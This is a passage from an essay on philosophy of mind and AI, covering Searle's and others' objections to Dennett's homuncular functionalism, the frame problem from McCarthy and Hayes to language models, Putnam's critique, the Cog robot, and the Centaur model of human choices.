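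McCarthy makes a more radical suggestion in a note on another chapter. He doubts that a representation has to be a representation to someone, and prefers to call it a representation relative to a theory. If he is right, the argument fails to show that a homunculus is needed, because an inner state is a representation if it has the right place in a good theory of the system, and nobody inside has to read it. But somebody outside has to have the theory, which leads to a harder objection.

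### Searle on zeros and ones

The philosopher John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), attacks the discharge of homunculi at its lowest level. This objection is separate from his Chinese Room argument, which concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines a computer that multiplies six by eight. The homunculus at the top can multiply, the one below can only add, those below that can only convert numbers to binary, and those at the bottom can only say "Zero one, zero one". Searle argues that the states at the bottom are physically voltages, and that a voltage is a 1 only if someone treats it as a 1. He concludes that the series still depends on an outside interpreter, which Dennett claimed to have removed.

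Needing an interpreter is not a problem for an ordinary computer, because the user is one, but Searle thinks a brain has none. He says that asking how the visual system computes an object's distance using the size of its image on the retina is like asking how a nail computes how far to travel into a board. In his view, an outsider can describe either process as a computation, but nobody can discover that it is one.

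The adder shows that Searle is partly right, since the physics of the circuit doesn't determine which numbers it is adding. Suppose someone counts low voltages as 1 and high voltages as 0. Nothing in the circuit changes, but the inputs are now 1001 and 1100, or 9 and 12. The carry into the ones column, which was 0, is now 1, and the output, with its final carry, is 10110. The same voltages that represented 6 + 3 = 9 now represent 9 + 12 + 1 = 22. The descriptions of the gates change too, since a gate that output 1 only when both inputs were 1 now outputs 1 when either is.

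It doesn't follow that we need a homunculus after all. Hume's Problem required an inner reader because a representation without one seemed to have no effect on what the person did. But the voltages have the same effects whatever anyone calls them. If we connect the output wires to a lock that opens only for the pattern high, low, low, high, that pattern will open the lock without anyone reading it. So breaking a task into simpler tasks explains how inner states can affect what a person does without a reader, though it doesn't explain why a state stands for six rather than nine, as a complete theory of representation would have to.

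Searle also claims that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. He concedes that a tighter definition that required the right causal relations between states could probably block this result. The adder would give the right answer for any of the 256 possible pairs of four-digit inputs, which nobody could get from a wall. But Searle insists that computation would still depend on an observer under the tighter definition, and the example of the swapped labels supports this.

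Dennett's *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993) concerns the book in which Searle developed this position. Dennett objects that, to keep meaning out of unconscious brain processes, Searle also has to deny that hearts really have functions. On Searle's view, hearts only have effects, some of which people care about. Dennett concludes that on this view aeroplane wings are really for flying but eagles' wings are not, and that a biologist who called eagles' wings display racks for decorative feathers would be no further from the truth than one who called them adaptations for flight.

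Dennett doesn't think that functions are entirely independent of observers, and he says that others have viewed him with suspicion for this. But he wants a middle position on which some interpretations are better than others. He imagines neurophysiologists who find that one state of a spider's nervous system represents where the fly is in the web and another represents the best route to it. That interpretation would be justified because it would explain how the spider catches flies, whereas interpreting the nail explains nothing. Searle can still reply that a useful interpretation is only an interpretation, and Dennett can't easily deny this because he defines intentional systems by how well someone can predict them.

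### How stupid can a homunculus be?

Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, rejects both Dennett's version of the strategy and an earlier one published by the psychologist Fred Attneave in 1961. Attneave had argued that a regress arises only "if we try to make the homunculus do everything". Nizami thinks Dennett's scheme derives from Attneave's and that both men merely redefine the homunculus. On Nizami's account, a homunculus by definition has all the abilities of its host, so a more stupid one doesn't count. Dennett can accept this definition, because he claims that psychology never needed a homunculus in that sense.

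Nizami also takes the homunculi to be neurons, and points out that neurons can't sit inside one another. But the boxes in a flow chart are jobs, and adding up one column is part of adding 6 and 3 without being physically inside anything. Nizami similarly misreads the trade-off as placing the cleverest homunculi near the retina and the most stupid ones deep in the brain, the reverse of what physiologists believe. Dennett argues that later stages can be less clever than they would have to be if they worked from raw input, which doesn't imply that they are less clever than the retina.

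Nizami has a better argument about the bottom of the series. Saying yes or no means making a decision, which is something whole people do, so even the most stupid homunculus still has an ability that needs explaining. Nizami supports this with a 1980 critique by the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued that however small and simple we make the parts, we are still describing them as handling information. For the adder, at least, this is wrong. We can say that a gate "decides", but a description of its transistors explains everything it does without that word.

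Nobody has a comparable description of how conscious experience arises. Nizami prefers to say that thinking and discriminating emerge from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons, which Dennett could also say. Without an account of how they emerge, this claim only restates the problem, and Nizami admits that true emergence may be incomprehensible.

In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor objects from the opposite side. Figdor sees no general reason why parts must be more stupid than wholes. A planet rotates, for example, and so do the nuclei of its atoms. Psychologists have applied the same mathematical model of learning, in which a system predicts rewards, to whole animals and to groups of neurons. Figdor argues that if neurons really predict, it is not a fallacy to say that they do.

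The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker had made a related complaint against Dennett, that it makes no sense to ascribe psychological abilities to parts of a person. Dennett answered that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of these abilities. Figdor thinks this makes his theory too hard to refute, because he can dismiss any evidence that a part has a real mental ability as evidence of a pseudo one. This is a good objection to requiring every level to be more stupid than the last. But Figdor agrees that an explanation which repeats an ability is incomplete until someone says what the ability is, and hopes that mathematical models will do this. So the explanation still has to reach something that doesn't take the ability for granted, even if the levels don't get steadily more stupid.

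### Dennett's revisions

Dennett changed his mind about who deserved credit for breaking the regress, and later about what the homunculi are like. He had already qualified his claim in a footnote to the 1978 essay. Weizenbaum had told him that Turing saw from the beginning that computers could in principle break the regress, and the philosopher George Smith had pointed him to similar remarks by the mathematician John von Neumann. Dennett replied that showing in detail how to do something is a different achievement from declaring it possible, and that before AI the general idea had given psychologists "encouragement but scant guidance".

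Ten years later, Dennett conceded more. In an endnote to his 1988 reply to Putnam, he allows that Putnam could say, "with some justice", that computer science in general, and not AI in particular, had broken the regress. The adder supports this, since it is ordinary computer engineering and contains no AI. AI arguably still extended the method to tasks such as planning and following instructions. In Edge's *The Computational Perspective*, Dennett gives the credit to "the ideas of computation" and doesn't single out AI.

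The bigger change came in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008), his reply when the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. Dennett says that he still finds the strategy "basically right" but regrets the words "committee" and "machine". A committee suggests an orderly bureaucracy, which suited the AI programs of the 1970s but is "profoundly unbiological". "Machine" suggests a computer, where every circuit gets the power it needs and no part has to struggle to survive. Dennett had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners gain influence in their networks. He writes that he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". In his revised view, a machine could still replace a neuron, but the neuron is also a small agent with its own needs.

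In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* (2013), Dennett still champions the idea that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike a laptop. He describes the brain as "more like anarchy with some elements of democracy" in a passage from the talk that Gizmodo quotes. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), he compares it to a termite colony, which builds a castle without a leader, and calls each neuron more clueless than a termite. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2008, because a neuron can compete without understanding anything.

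By *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett had moved the mindless bottom level inside the neuron, to its motor proteins and microtubules. Gessell and De Brigard, in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (2018), argue that this causes more trouble than he realised. A psychologist who works down from memory expects to find parts that encode and parts that retrieve. But a biologist who works up from neurons with their own needs may find a network that predicts some property important to the network but absent from any analysis of remembering, so the two hierarchies might have no level in common.

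This doesn't bring back the regress, because the proteins are as mindless as the gates in the adder. But it damages the top-down strategy that Dennett recommended in 1978, which was supposed to eventually reach "elements familiar to the biologists". A theorist could discharge all the homunculi in a flow chart and still not describe how a brain performs the task.

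## The frame problem and later tests of the essay's thesis, 1979 to 2026

Most of Dennett's 1978 discussion of AI's achievements is about Hume's Problem, but he ends the essay with two other topics on which he thought AI could help philosophers. He says only that AI researchers had put an old dispute about mental images into a clearer framework. He says more about the frame problem, which is how a system works out what changes and what stays the same when it acts.

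### Stating what doesn't change

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, while trying to get computers to plan by logical deduction. One of their examples was a proof that a person can get into conversation with someone by looking up a number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add the obvious assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book, because nothing in the logic guaranteed it.

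The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example, with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

In one example of the frame problem, a program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because its rules for painting and moving leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add two "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting an object doesn't change its position.

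Two extra statements are easy to write, but 20 actions and 100 properties make 2,000 action-property pairs, and nearly every pair needs a frame axiom. If each action changes three properties, the programmer has to write 60 statements about what changes and 1,940 about what doesn't. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a shorter way to say that everything else stays the same. Their problem has little to do with Minsky's frames, and in *Comments on Brainstorms* McCarthy calls the connection "tenuous".

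### Dennett's robots

Dennett's version of the frame problem in the 1978 essay is about how a creature keeps its beliefs up to date, not about writing axioms. When a creature with many beliefs acts, the world changes and many of those beliefs go out of date. It can't correct them all by looking, since many of the changes it knows about happen out of its sight, so it must have some internal way of revising them. Philosophers had traditionally treated beliefs as a set of propositions and reasoning as deduction from them. Dennett thought the number of possible deductions would swamp any system that worked only this way.

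Dennett explained the frame problem at length in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), which opens with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but hadn't realised that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. So the designers teach their next robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

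R2D1 fails because it has to deduce each implication and judge its relevance before ignoring it, so the sorting saves it no work. Dennett wanted to know how a system could ignore most of what it knows without going through it all first.

People manage this whenever they make a midnight snack. Dennett has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with the hand that is holding the jar. People don't notice themselves using such knowledge, and he thinks this is partly why philosophers missed the problem. Hume's associations could link cookies to a spanking, and so to pain, but Hume didn't explain how to build an idea of pain that makes a child stop taking cookies rather than recite a poem. Dennett compares this to explaining that a magician only appears to saw a woman in half, then saying that how he does it is "not our department". AI researchers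 had to work out how, because their computers started with no knowledge.

Dennett distinguishes the frame problem from the old problem of induction, of what to expect given past experience, though some people thought they were the same. To show the difference, he gives R1D1 perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The robot knows that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It still has to find the expectation about the bomb in time.

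Dennett had no solution to the frame problem. He thought that frames and scripts solved an agent's problems in advance, and that programs that relied on them behaved like insects when the world departed from the stereotype. New logics for jumping to conclusions looked better, but he suspected that they were "cognitive wheels", designs that, like wheels, may be elegant but are profoundly unbiological. Even if such a logic worked in a robot, it might reveal nothing about how people do the same thing.

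### Two problems with one name

Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term, which he did because he thought solving the narrow problem might only push the difficulty somewhere else. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy agreed with most of the paper but wanted to keep the old name for the narrow problem. For the broad one he liked "prediction problem", which he credited to the AI researcher Drew McDermott. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), McCarthy again defined the frame problem as that of avoiding having to state what doesn't change.

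Jerry Fodor had used the frame problem to argue that nobody could give a computational account of how people decide what to believe. Hayes replied in 1987 that Fodor didn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas, and McDermott subtitled his paper of that year "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) likewise describes the philosophers' objections as "merely superficially related" to the original frame problem.

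They had a point, because the narrow problem turned out to be soluble. In 1985 McCarthy already considered it "essentially solved". In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so a programmer can't write a rule such as "things stay the same unless there is evidence that they have changed". "Non-monotonic" logics allow such rules, and a program that uses such a logic can withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information.

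McCarthy was a little early. In 1987 Steve Hanks and McDermott published what is now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man, who obviously dies. But a logic that only minimizes changes also permits a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. The unloading replaces the death, so this story involves no more changes than the expected one, and the logic can't rule it out.

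Lenhart Schubert found a way to stay within ordinary logic. In *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* (1990), he remarks that the old frame axioms are implausible in a world with other agents, since someone else might move a person's possessions while he consults a phone book. Schubert instead states, for each property, which actions could have changed it. For example, if an object's colour changes only when someone paints it, and nobody has painted it, then its colour is the same. For 100 properties, this takes about 100 statements, while the old method took nearly 2,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved".

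None of this would have saved R1 unless its designers had thought to include a rule about things on wagons. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which a robot takes a cup containing a spoon out of a cupboard. Most AI programs follow what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, and update only the facts that their actions directly concern. This is quick, but the robot still believes that the spoon is in the cupboard. Fodor thought that no list of rules would be enough, because anything might be relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to realise first that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

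McDermott answered that people forget the spoon too, which is a fair reason not to demand perfection from a robot. But people remember the spoon often enough that their success needs explaining, so Dennett was right that a problem remained after the logicians had finished their work.

### Putnam's challenge

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that AI had taught philosophers nothing important about the mind. He thought the field alternated between searching for a single Master Program and accepting that intelligence is "one damned thing after another". If the second view was right, the number of things to program might be astronomical. Someone could try to give a machine everything a sophisticated person knows, but he expected this to take generations, if anyone could do it at all, and the result to be "dreadfully unimaginative".

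Dennett replied that Putnam was blaming AI for failing to solve in twenty-five years what philosophers had failed to solve in two thousand. He added that philosophers, of all people, should value a new problem as much as a solution, and that AI had given them the frame problem. In his view, Plato almost saw this problem when he compared knowledge to birds in an aviary, which their owner still has to catch, but Plato underestimated how hard it is to get the right bird to come at the right moment. Dennett thought later philosophers missed the problem because they cared more about certainty than about speed.

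This is a good answer if it refers to the broad problem, because few philosophers needed to shorten a list of axioms. AI may not deserve all the credit, though. Dennett had noticed that many of the complaints in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, come close to describing the frame problem but don't name it. Dreyfus was criticising people who wrote programs, but he wrote none himself.

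Dennett also argued that philosophers are hardly ever surprised by their own thought experiments, whereas AI researchers are surprised by their programs all the time. Both begin with hunches and arguments about what must work, but AI researchers then build the system and find out whether it does. Putnam's imaginary machine closely resembled a real project, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, whose staff were writing down by hand the common knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have. Dennett reported that most leading AI researchers shared Putnam's low opinion of Cyc, and added, "we shall see". Cyc ran for decades and never came near human common sense, so Putnam judged that approach well. But language models later picked up a great deal of this knowledge from text without anyone formalising it, so Cyc's failure did not show that no machine could have it.

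McCarthy had the opposite complaint, that Dennett was still too much of a philosopher. In *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, McCarthy (1988) calls him one of the philosophers closest to AI in attitude but not concrete enough to be useful. For example, a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder needs a definition of "can" on which it can paint either first, in order to work out that starting with the ceiling will keep paint off its feet. McCarthy and Hayes had offered one in 1969, and McCarthy found nothing as definite in Dennett's book on free will.

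### Robots and artificial life

In the 1990s, Dennett joined the team building Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), he took up the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's principle that it is much easier to work out what a machine will do if you built its insides than to work out its insides from what it does. In *Artificial Life as Philosophy*, a two-page article from the same year, he urged philosophers to treat the simulation of lifelike processes as a new way of doing philosophy as well as a new subject for it.

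In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) told a group of roboticists that they were doing philosophy without realising it. He repeated his 1978 claim that such work consists of thought experiments, but gave a less flattering reason: when a robot doesn't behave as its builders expected, they can tinker with it until it demonstrates what they wanted to show. Dennett approved of this. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa had described much of philosophy as "intellectual tennis without a net", and Dennett told the roboticists that they at least had a net, though one of variable height.

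Dennett was right that a robot that works after much adjustment still proves that some design can do the job. But the adjusted robot doesn't show how many designs failed first or how narrow the conditions for success are. In 1978 he counted such failures among AI's most useful results, but they are useful only if the builders report them.

Cog fell short of the plans for it. Dennett hoped that it would acquire language, curiosity, fear and friendship as its builders made it more complex. Bryson (2006), who had worked on Cog as a graduate student, writes in *The attentional spotlight* that one intention was to test Dennett's "multiple drafts" theory, which says that consciousness has no single place in the brain where everything comes together. Nobody had fully carried out that test.

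Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, agrees that simulations are thought experiments but denies that anyone could do them in an armchair. He describes Craig Reynolds's Boids, simulated birds that follow three rules: keep a minimum distance from nearby birds, match their speed and direction, and steer toward their centre. The flock divides around a column and rejoins, although none of the rules is about flocks. Bedau thinks the only way to find out whether simple rules will produce such behaviour is generally to run them. This fits Dennett's remark to Putnam about surprise much better than it fits his earlier comparison with superfluous cannonballs.

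Bedau then applies the method to Dennett's own claim, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that natural selection produced mind, language and morality. Dennett never built a model to check this, so Bedau says he is "only guessing". That is too strong, since biologists also have fossils, genes and living species as evidence. But Dennett was open to the criticism, because he had spent years praising computers as a way to expose wishful thinking.

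Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, propose putting simulated toddlers in simulated worlds. Two of them, Abby and Billy, hear coyotes at night, and each opens a mental file for the unknown animal. Philosophers might argue about whether the two share the concept of a coyote. The programmer can see everything in the world and in both heads, and so can say what each file contains and what caused it without settling that argument. Much of this would work equally well on paper, but the computer becomes useful when the toddlers start to learn and their files change in ways that nobody worked out beforehand.

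### Language models and the bomb on the wagon

Large language models gave Dennett the kind of surprise he had recommended. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he says they were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me", and that some of their developers had no idea the models would get so good so fast.

The narrow frame problem doesn't arise for these models in its original form, since they don't work from a list of axioms. The broad one does, because a model that controls an agent still has to take account of the bomb on the wagon. Language models resemble Dennett's robot R2D1 in one respect, though he didn't make the comparison himself. In the standard design, a model that is choosing its next word gives a numerical weight to every earlier piece of the text, so like R2D1 it has to process everything, including the many items it then ignores. This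 is practical for the model because each weight takes a little arithmetic rather than a proof, and the hardware calculates a great many at once. Perhaps R2D1's trouble was the amount of work each item took more than the number of items. Calculating weights quickly still doesn't help if the model gives the bomb a low one.

Tests of this have mostly relied on written answers. Oved and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models could describe a ball or a coconut correctly but couldn't reason about how a round object would affect the stability of a structure. Much stronger models have since replaced those. Shoko Oka's *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gave thirteen models a task based on the frame problem, five times each, and several commercial models scored consistently well. But Dennett's robot R1 would also have done well on a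 written test, at least if someone had asked it where the bomb was, and it failed because nobody did. A better test would give an agent a job with a side effect that the instructions don't mention.

Fluent answers also make it harder to follow the 1978 essay's advice to be "properly unimpressed" by lifelike output. By 2023 Dennett was warning that AI let anyone make "counterfeit people", which he thought could destroy the trust that civilisation depends on.

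### Centaur

The essay's question about psychological reality came up again with Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data had been held back from training better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment it also beat the specialised models psychologists had designed for the task.

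Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025) that Centaur's good predictions don't make it a theory of the mind. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, for example, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. It therefore lacks human memory limits, however well it predicts people's choices in other tasks.

Neither side relies on Dennett, but his point about the orrery applies here, because nobody has a commentary identifying which of Centaur's 70 billion parameters correspond to anything in a person. His remark about tinkering applies too, since training adjusted Centaur until it matched human choices. The test on new participants shows that Centaur did more than memorise those choices, but not that it makes them the way people do. By the standards of the 1978 essay, its psychological reality extends no further than its outward behaviour.

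Binz and colleagues also showed how such a model could help someone find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. The researchers had another language model propose a strategy that people might be following, and wrote it as a formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly but the formula had not, and used them to revise the formula. The final version combined two rules of thumb, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, was short enough for a psychologist to read and dispute.
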